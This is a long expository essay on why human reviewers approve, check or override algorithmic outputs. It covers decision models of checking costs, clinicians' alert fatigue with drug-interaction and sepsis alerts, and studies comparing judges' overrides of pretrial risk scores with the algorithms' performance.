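For the doctor, the limit is 1, so she would start checking if she lost 0.9 per check instead of 1.5. The caseworker loses 5 by overriding an output and only 2 by approving an error, so she would approve every output even if she were certain that all of them were wrong. Finding errors therefore gains her nothing, and she would go on approving outputs even if she lost nothing by checking. Better tools for checking won't help her unless her employer also reduces what she loses by overriding or gives her more reason to care about errors.

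Fear of blame can lead to the same behaviour even when no paperwork is involved. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra personal penalty when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Suppose a judge thinks a needless jailing and a harmful release are equally bad. She should then release anyone whose risk of offending or failing to appear is 50% or less. If a harmful release against the algorithm's advice would be three times as bad for her as either mistake normally is, then when the algorithm advises jail, she will release only people whose risk is 25% or less. She will follow the advice to jail those between 25% and 50%, even though she believes each of them would probably have caused no trouble.

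In the terms of the caseworker example, the judge's fear raises *Lo* rather than *e*, which affects which remedy could work. If the caseworker had no reports to file but expected a loss of 12 for overriding a right output, she would still approve everything. In this case, though, a quick check would help, because it would protect her from the mistake she feared. With *k* at 0.5, her expected loss would be lower if she checked than if she approved without checking.

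In the model, more distrust doesn't always make a reviewer more careful. The doctor approves everything if she thinks fewer than 15% of the outputs are wrong, checks if she thinks 15% to 25% are, and overrides everything if she thinks more than 25% are. Her decisions are informative only in the middle range, where she distrusts the system a little. The pharmacist can check more quickly, so her behavior depends much less on her opinion of the system, and she checks at any suspected error rate between 5% and 75%.

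Behaviour can also change suddenly in more elaborate models. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. For any given amount of checking, her expected benefit changes linearly with the share of work she hands over, so her best choice is nearly always to hand over all of it or none. Two workers with slightly different skill at finding the AI's errors can therefore behave very differently, even though both are rational and neither misjudges the AI. An organisation shouldn't assume that a reviewer who overrides everything and one who approves everything hold opposite opinions of the system.

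Some experiments support the assumption that people check when it suits them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. It argues that shallow review is rational for a well-meaning programmer if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurred images for a target with help from an imperfect system. Everyone lost the same number of points for taking a second look. Students told that the task was cancer screening took more second looks than those told it was tissue categorisation, mainly when the system was prone to false alarms. The "cancer" group also saw red and green signals and heard the system called an alarm, so the imagined stakes may not fully explain the difference.

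### What the model leaves out

In the model, every output is equally likely to be wrong, but real reviewers can often see that some look worse than others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the risk of an error and checks the draft only if the risk is high enough. She checks fewer drafts when more work is waiting, and more when a missed error would do more harm or her checks are more likely to find errors. Even on a busy day, her decisions can be informative as long as her first glance gives her some idea of which drafts are wrong.

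A reviewer's estimate of *p* can also be wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and give each error too much weight. If only 10% of the outputs were wrong, the doctor would do better to approve them all. But because she overrides without checking, she may never find out unless someone tells her which outputs were right.

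Past exposure to recommendations can itself change how a reviewer responds to new ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who can respond to only a limited number of "high risk" flags, and who responds less as they become more frequent. She needn't know whether any of the flags were right, so she could come to ignore them without distrusting them. The paper also describes the opposite possibility, that frequent recommendations make her more likely to follow them. Both effects depend on earlier recommendations, so a model of a single decision can't represent them.

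Resentment could be treated as a negative value of *e*, meaning the reviewer gets some satisfaction from overriding. Suppose the pharmacist thinks only 10% of the outputs are wrong. Normally she would check them, but if each override were worth 2 to her as a small act of protest, she would override them all. Another resentful reviewer might approve everything in the hope that the system would fail publicly and her employer would withdraw it. The formulas do not predict which a person will choose.

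Habit is harder to fit into this explanation, because a reviewer acting out of habit isn't weighing whether checking is worth the effort. If her employer makes checking easier, she may not notice that her old routine no longer makes sense. The students in the plant had little time to form such routines, so the experiments can't show how quickly someone who has dismissed alerts for years would start checking them again.

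Professional duty makes reviewers more likely to check. If the doctor felt that any unchecked decision added a loss of 1, however it turned out, her loss would be 2 from overriding and 1.5 from checking, so she would check. The students who kept checking alarms that were nearly always false may have felt something similar, although they were only pretending to run a chemical plant. A strong sense of duty could keep a distrustful reviewer's decisions informative, but checking takes time, and a heavier workload made some of the students give up.

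## What do clinicians do with alerts they have stopped believing?

Doctors who prescribe by computer may work with unreliable alerts for years, unlike the students in the simulated chemical plant. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and test results. If the order breaks one of its rules, a window interrupts the doctor with a description of the hazard. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert, often after picking a reason such as "will monitor" from a list. Many clinics also use reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations. These reminders usually appear when someone opens the patient's record.

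For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. Many recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. One described the process as "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel". Another would read an alert once, decide it wasn't relevant, and forget by the next day which drugs it mentioned.

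Many of these doctors thought going by appearance was an efficient way to deal with familiar alerts, and some still found the alerts useful as a brief prompt. But a doctor who does this may mistake one alert for another, because different types, such as allergy and drug interaction warnings, often looked the same.

### What an 80% override rate can mean

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, gives the broadest recent estimate of how often clinicians override drug-interaction alerts. It covers 44 studies of how clinicians respond to these alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The rate of inappropriate overrides varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the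 studies examined what happened to patients.

As at the Leuven hospital, many alerts should be overridden. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department in which 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts. Perfect judgement would have led them to override 92.7%, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether they were judging the alerts well or not judging them at all.

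A small share of alerts can prevent serious harm. The same article cites a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off an alert. Accepting all the alerts would probably have prevented three deaths and 45 disabilities, which is about one death or disability per 5,800 alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the systematic review of 23 studies, lists five that examined harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug events.

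A doctor can therefore be right about nearly every alert she dismisses and still miss most of the important ones. Straichman and colleagues, whose results appear in the same review, studied an academic medical centre in late 2013. Doctors there overrode 96.2% of alerts, and a pharmacist judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. The other 15.5% came to about 15% of all alerts, while doctors accepted only 3.8% of alerts. Even if every alert they accepted was correct, they overrode about 80% of the correct ones. In that best case, they accepted about 20% of the correct alerts and none of the incorrect ones, so their decisions revealed little about which alerts were correct.

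This calculation treats an inappropriate override as the dismissal of a correct alert, which is only roughly true. Doctors sometimes have good reason to override a correct alert, such as when they will monitor the patient, so the true number of correct alerts is probably higher.

### Fatigue or misjudgement?

The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, a decline in appropriate responses after too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers seldom measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

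Ray and colleagues argue that comparing override rates across types of alert would help show whether fatigue is causing inappropriate overrides. Clinicians worn down by alerts should override every type at a similar rate, so the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. If clinicians override some types much more than others, they are still telling the types apart, and any inappropriate overrides are more likely to come from misjudging a hazard or from a badly designed warning.

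A hospital could help tired clinicians by making alerts more specific, but this may do little for clinicians who underestimate drug interactions, and it could remove warnings that patients need. Showing those clinicians more clearly how severe an interaction is might work better.

Their example is Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. The table gives results for six of the eight types of alert, as listed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column is a minimum, calculated by assuming that every alert the doctors accepted was right.

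| What the alert concerned | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that evaluators found appropriate | Right alerts that doctors overrode (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 71% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 70% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 76% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 22% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 7% |

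Ray and colleagues point out that interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They suggest that doctors may have selectively underestimated these alerts. The variation in override rates supports this explanation, since a doctor who had stopped distinguishing between alerts would not override 85% of one type and 29% of another.

The kidney alerts complicate this reading. Evaluators found just as few of those overrides appropriate, yet doctors overrode kidney alerts almost exactly as often as allergy alerts, which they were usually right to override. Fatigue could explain the similar rates, as could a mistaken belief that kidney warnings are as unreliable as allergy warnings, and the same clinic may have had both problems.

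Similar override rates across categories are also weaker evidence of fatigue than the argument implies. At Straichman's medical centre, doctors overrode between 92% and 96% of alerts in every category, including 96% of those about major drug interactions. Exhausted doctors could have produced that pattern, but so could doctors who had distrusted the software from the start, or careful doctors faced with alerts that were nearly all wrong.

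Ray and colleagues propose that future studies measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They list distrust, mental overload and desensitisation as possible mechanisms. The proposal is untested, but it has the advantage of not counting a rise in correct dismissals as fatigue. It would miss a clinician who ignored the alerts from the start, because her responses would show no fall.

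### Repeated alerts and busy clinicians

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One was overload, in which people with too much to process can't separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013, covering about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

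The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.

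These results support a version of the overload explanation in which uninformative alerts lead clinicians to dismiss alerts. They don't rule out time pressure, because a yearly count of visits is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared. The junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said they dismissed more alerts on ward rounds and after-hours shifts.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients seen late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

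In their data on repeated drug alerts, clinicians who overrode the first alert overrode 99.9% of the repeats. This is weak evidence of blind habit, because clinicians overrode more than 99% of all drug alerts, which left hardly any room for the rate to rise. A more useful comparison is with clinicians who accepted the first alert, who overrode only 58.4% of the repeats. Later decisions were clearly associated with earlier ones, but that could reflect habit, a settled view of the alert, or a patient for whom the first decision was still correct.

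A later study, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), gives some support to the last possibility. It examined gene-based warnings about common painkillers. Clinicians were more likely to override the warning with each additional alert and when the patient had taken the drug before. They accepted it more often after a long gap between prescriptions, with a jump at around 409 days. A doctor who has seen a patient tolerate a drug has better evidence about that patient than the alert provides, and may dismiss the warning without distrusting the system in general.

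Acceptance also varied by profession. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for patient complexity. They suggest that nurse practitioners may defer more because they have less training in pharmacology. Both groups accepted too few alerts for their decisions to depend much on them.

The records didn't include how severe the hazards were or whether the overrides were appropriate, so the study can't show whether repeated alerts made clinicians worse at spotting the ones that mattered. Ancker and colleagues cite a small review of patient charts that addressed this question for drug interactions, and it found that the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. That is closer to evidence of harm from bad alerts,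 because the clinicians were dismissing warnings that experts thought they should have heeded.

### What clinicians say about trust and irritation

Override records can't show whether a clinician disbelieved an alert or just resented the interruption. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care (2025)* brings together nine studies, mostly interviews and focus groups, in which general practitioners in Europe and Australia discussed alerts and reminders.

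Some of the GPs' complaints were about accuracy. In one study, GPs found drug interactions in printed textbooks that their prescribing software had missed, which gave them a reason to doubt it besides false alarms. Another GP said that medical school had taught doctors "to be sceptical, until we've got the evidence", and wanted to see the trials behind a recommendation. In two of the studies, GPs who had seen earlier systems fail were still cynical about alerts, and better evidence might not quickly change their minds.

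Other complaints gave GPs reason to resent the software rather than distrust it, because they would have applied even if it were perfectly accurate. One GP compared a pop-up to somebody bursting through the door during a consultation. Another objected that the software left "no sort of autonomy of the GP". A third had to choose from a list of actions before closing an alert, and worried that not having called an ambulance would make her look like "a rubbish doctor".

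The same review also reports plenty of praise for alerts. GPs valued reminders of tasks they had forgotten, and some said that alerts had taught them about risks they now recognised unaided. One said that even if you dismiss an alert immediately, "at least that millisecond you've thought about it". In a record of overrides, that GP would have appeared to reject the alerts. But the nine studies asked for opinions, and people may overestimate how much they think about an alert before dismissing it.

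Distrust of particular alerts can spread. Most of the Australian doctors found only certain alerts tiresome, but some told Newton and colleagues that a run of irrelevant ones had made them "suspicious of alerts in general". One doctor no longer relied on the hospital's alerts at all, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey of fatigue could miss this doctor, whose distrust was greater than that of colleagues who still found the alerts tiring.

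New doctors also learned how to treat alerts by watching their colleagues dismiss them. Some had never lost trust in the alerts, because they had never had a chance to form their own opinion. Others dismissed an alert because a senior doctor had told them to prescribe the drug. Acting on the alert might have meant challenging that doctor, so the override reflects the hierarchy more than the junior doctor's trust in the software.

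### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs fast treatment, which makes it a natural target for predictive alerts. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model estimated a patient's risk of sepsis from their recorded data and alerted staff if the estimate was high enough.

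*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused alerts from its sepsis prediction model in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many during the first wave of COVID-19. A validation study published in 2021 examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model sent alerts for 18% of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. A flagged patient had a 12% chance of having or developing sepsis during the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

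Clinicians who distrusted the alerts had good reason. But flagged patients had a 12% chance of sepsis, so evaluating all of them would still be worthwhile if missing a case were more than about seven times as bad as a needless evaluation. Because sepsis can kill quickly, many hospitals would accept the needless evaluations, provided that the alerts gave staff new information.

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas during 2023. Only 7.6% of alerts came within the six hours before sepsis began. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after onset. Dismissing such an alert, though it is correct, does no harm if the team is already treating the patient. Counting the dismissal as a mistake in that case would make the clinicians look less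 careful than they were.

How widely clinicians ignored the model is less certain than its poor accuracy. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), an opinion article, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The figure is second-hand, and staff may have examined patients without acknowledging the alerts.

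Interviews give a milder picture. For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues interviewed five doctors and five nurses in Chicago who were using the original model in late 2023. Six viewed it positively, two neutrally and two negatively. All five who saw the alert once a day or less were positive, compared with one of the five who saw it more often. Interviewees dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent care, or concerned patients whom colleagues were already evaluating for sepsis. With only ten volunteers, the study can't establish how common these views were, but it shows that some people who dismissed alerts still thought the system was worth having.

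The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins, had a better reception. Mirugwe attributes much of its success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it around their work. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at a 285-bed hospital that had relied on a rule-based sepsis pop-up. Between October 2018 and April 2019, researchers interviewed 20 clinicians there who used TREWS in their daily work.

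Results published in 2022 covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* adds that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on and may have responded fastest to patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, so the comparison can't show how many lives their engagement saved.

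The comparison also can't isolate the effect of trust, because TREWS and Epic's model used different data and definitions of sepsis, in hospitals that gave staff different amounts of support. Clinicians may have engaged with TREWS because they had helped shape it, because its alerts were more often right, or both.

In 2022 Epic released an improved version of its model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old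 one.

Even with the new version, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a time after the first, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Silencing can also hide the alerts that matter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled the effect of silencing in one regional health system that had not tuned the new version to its patients. With silencing, the chance that the model would score a case of sepsis above a case without it fell to 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5. Patients who developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which suppressed the later alerts that would have come in time.

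## Do judges who override pretrial risk scores improve on them?

Like doctors, judges in the United States often override software meant to help them. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial on a promise to return, attach conditions such as supervision, demand money as bail, or order detention. Hearings often last only a few minutes. Many courts give the judge a *pretrial risk score*, which uses records of past cases to estimate how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. By 2022, eleven states used such tools statewide, and 228 counties in other states also used them, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024).

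Some courts add a *release recommendation* to the risk score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the two because a score only predicts risk, while a recommendation also reflects someone's view of how much risk is acceptable. Two counties could use the same score and give judges opposite advice about the same defendant.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough test of judges' overrides. It covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a report scoring each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The scores added up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. Defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, were recommended for detention. The rest were recommended for release, usually with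 regular check-ins. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing began.

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They still took the recommendations into account, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

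As with drug alerts, the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were any good. Defendants whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released in line with it. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have knowingly accepted more of it because they think the city jails too many people.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

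A judge can override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make at the judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those she releases go on to miss court or be arrested again, which the paper calls "pretrial misconduct". The researchers rank all defendants by risk score and find the cutoff that puts the lowest-scoring 80% below it. They then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released exactly those people. The judge's result is

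difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If the algorithm's rate were 14%, her difference would be +2 points, meaning she chose whom to release less well than the algorithm would have. A judge who ranked people exactly as the algorithm did would have a difference of zero, however lenient or strict she was.

The algorithm's rate is hard to estimate because some of the people it would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Estimating their behaviour from that of similar people whom judges released could mislead, because the judges may have had good reasons for treating them differently.

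The way the court assigned cases offers a solution. The court ran day and night, with about 60 judges on a rotating schedule, so which judge defendants saw depended largely on when they were arrested. Among cases from the same kind of shift and the same period, assignment was close to random, so all the judges saw people of about the same average risk, both overall and among those below any given score.

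If one judge had released everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the figure the researchers needed. It would apply to the other judges too, because they saw the same mix of people. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for people below the cutoff against the misconduct rate among those she released. They then fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

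The line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for the whole sample and 13.8% for people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues repeated this at a range of cutoffs to get a figure to compare with each judge. Many judges had too few cases for a reliable individual result, so the main findings concern the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm, adjusted for chance.

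### Most judges did worse

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 percentage points), and 10% did better. The abstract of the version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same percentages.

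The 2023 working paper also compares judges with a lottery that releases people at random. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than the lottery, but the standard error is 14.1 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than the lottery.

At the release rate the algorithm recommended, its misconduct rate was 13.8%, only modestly better than the 14.7% for random release. A judge didn't have to make many poor overrides to lose that advantage.

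Some of the evidence doesn't depend on extrapolation. Misconduct rates among released defendants did not rise with judges' release rates. If judges were good at jailing the riskiest people first, lenient judges would have released riskier people than strict judges did, and those people would have had higher misconduct rates.

Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, the people the judges jailed were on average less risky than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate is uncertain by about two points either way, so this may not be true. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total number of incidents. Judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 cases.

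### What the better judges did differently

Some judges did consistently better than others, which luck alone would not explain. Angelova and colleagues split the caseloads of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half, and found that judges' results in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

To study the differences, they divided the judges into a low-skill group, who were at least 90% likely to have done worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. Despite its name, the high-skill group includes judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm.

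The two groups overrode at similar rates, and did so for people with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though this estimate is imprecise because there were so few judges.

The groups seem to have differed in how they used *private information*, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. The report might mention that a defendant was homeless, had no telephone or had threatened a witness. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. If the judges had decided as the model predicted, both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm. High-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions and low-skill judges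 did worse, so the other things they considered appear to have helped the first group and harmed the second.

Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people with warning notes on their reports, although both did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. High-skill judges more often used supervision and conditions concerning drugs and alcohol.

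The researchers also studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and the judge hearing it was usually not the one who had released the person. Even so, judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, mostly because they jailed people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The effect then wore off.

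In signal detection terms, the judges temporarily lowered the amount of evidence they needed to jail someone. The misconduct rate among the people they released barely changed, so there was no sign that they became better at telling who was risky. The release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. It fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and not at all among high-skill judges, although the gap between the two groups of judges is only slightly larger than chance might produce.

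Angelova and colleagues surveyed judges about what they considered important when setting money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to defendants' finances, mental health and substance use, and less to race. These answers fit the court records, but the survey had only 28 respondents, and judges may not know or admit what influences them. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and it would be risky to base a training programme on it.

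### Could the judges have been right after all?

The straight line used to estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released is a possible weakness, but Angelova and colleagues found similar results with curved lines. They also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone still in jail. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

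These checks depend on the near-random assignment of cases. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse. Assignment appeared balanced on every characteristic they could observe, but they couldn't test the others.

Differences in what the judges were trying to achieve don't seem to explain the result. A judge who cares far more about violence than about missed hearings might look unskilled when every kind of misconduct counts equally, but 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society. Racial fairness doesn't explain the result either. Among people of equal risk, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

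The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some may still have released people out of mercy or to keep them from losing their jobs. The researchers tested for such motives by repeating the analysis for groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse. A general preference for one group is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't rule out compassion for particular people, such as a parent with nobody to look after a child.

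The study counts defendants who can't pay money bail as detained, even if the judge set a low amount and expected them to go home. Some apparent errors in predicting misconduct may therefore be errors in predicting who could afford bail. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that low-skill judges did particularly badly when they set money bail. The defendant is detained either way, but a judge who misjudges people's finances needs different help from one who misjudges their risk.

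New arrests are also an imperfect outcome measure. They depend on where police patrol and whom they stop, so a person can look riskier without behaving any worse. Esthappan notes that critics make the same complaint about the records used to build risk scores. If the scores and the measured outcomes share this bias, the algorithm may look more accurate than it is.

None of these objections seems strong enough to reverse the main finding. In this city, most judges made release decisions less accurate when they overrode the algorithm, though a few improved them. This variation would matter to anyone deciding how much discretion to allow each judge. The study did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether distrust of the algorithm was responsible.

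### Were judges distrustful?

Judges in New York City depart from recommendations far more often, which might suggest distrust. The city's assessment scores people from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend all their court dates, and recommends releasing most of them without bail or supervision. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a John Jay College study, compared these recommendations with judges' decisions at 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023.

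| Charge | Share recommended for simple release | Judges agreed when the advice was to release | Judges agreed when the advice was not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always agreed with advice against simple release but often rejected advice in favour of it. They released only 39% of people who had a perfect score of 25 and faced a violent felony charge. According to Goh and colleagues, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025) found in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* that 96% of people with that score attended every court date.

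Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, all of which the assessment already considers. They may be right, but the validation covers only people whom judges released. The people whom judges held could have been less likely to return to court than those they released. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this possibility, but the New York study didn't.

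The judges may also have been pursuing a goal other than getting people back to court. When the tool recommended release, they followed it in 48% of violent felony cases involving assault but in only 11% of those involving firearms. New York law doesn't allow judges to set bail because they think someone is dangerous, though it does tell them to consider a history of using or possessing firearms. A judge could believe the prediction that a man with a gun charge will return to court and still refuse to release him, because she distrusts a tool that considers only whether people return.

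Race affected how often judges followed the advice. In violent felony cases where the advice was to release, judges released 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Differences in charges, criminal history and other recorded factors explained some of the gap between Black and white defendants, but 9 percentage points remained. Judges' responses to the same advice also varied by borough. For nonviolent felonies, Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations to release, while Manhattan and Staten Island judges followed about 40%.

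Goh and colleagues recognise that none of this shows that the judges distrusted the tool. Some judges may never have looked at the recommendation. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a judge who ignored the assessment would still often agree with it in misdemeanour cases, where she would release most people anyway.

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Many doubted the scores because they worried that the data were incomplete, that old convictions counted for too much, and that factors such as unemployment stood in for race or poverty.

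Despite their doubts, the judges still used the scores in some cases. One found a score "most useful when the score is either really high or really low". Another preferred to work out why someone had received a high score, but relied on the number when he had no time to read the file. He therefore relied on the score more when he was least able to check it, even though his opinion of it hadn't changed.

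Judges also set aside scores that conflicted with their own view of a charge. One judge described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of crack cocaine because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who had used a high-capacity gun magazine. She may have been right both times, but we can't tell from interviews, and Esthappan did not measure how such decisions turned out.

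Judges also worried about public opinion. They feared that if they released someone who then hurt somebody, the case could end up in the news and they could lose an election. They faced no similar penalty for jailing a harmless person. Citing a score offered some protection, and one judge admitted doing so to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. When a score didn't support their decision, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it and give their own reasons. A reviewer who behaves like this may follow a score she doubts or override one she believes, depending on which is easier to defend.

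This selective use may be common. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, while 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges always or often made decisions that matched the recommendations but did not always or often agree with the scores. In later interviews, DeMichele and colleagues found that judges valued the scores but had concerns about their accuracy, which affected how they used the scores from case to case. Their 2021 paper's title calls this the "intuitive-override model".

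There is also some evidence that judges resent risk scores. Esthappan describes research by Christin in a southern county where judges saw the scores as a way of monitoring them and eroding their professional skill. They effectively ignored the scores. A more accurate tool might not have won them over, since they objected to its effect on their job. Albright cites a 2023 study by Pruss of judges' resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending as one of several showing that courts use algorithms in ways people don't expect. It is hard to tell from court records whether a judge ignored a score or overrode it, but a judge who never looks at a score cannot be correcting its errors.

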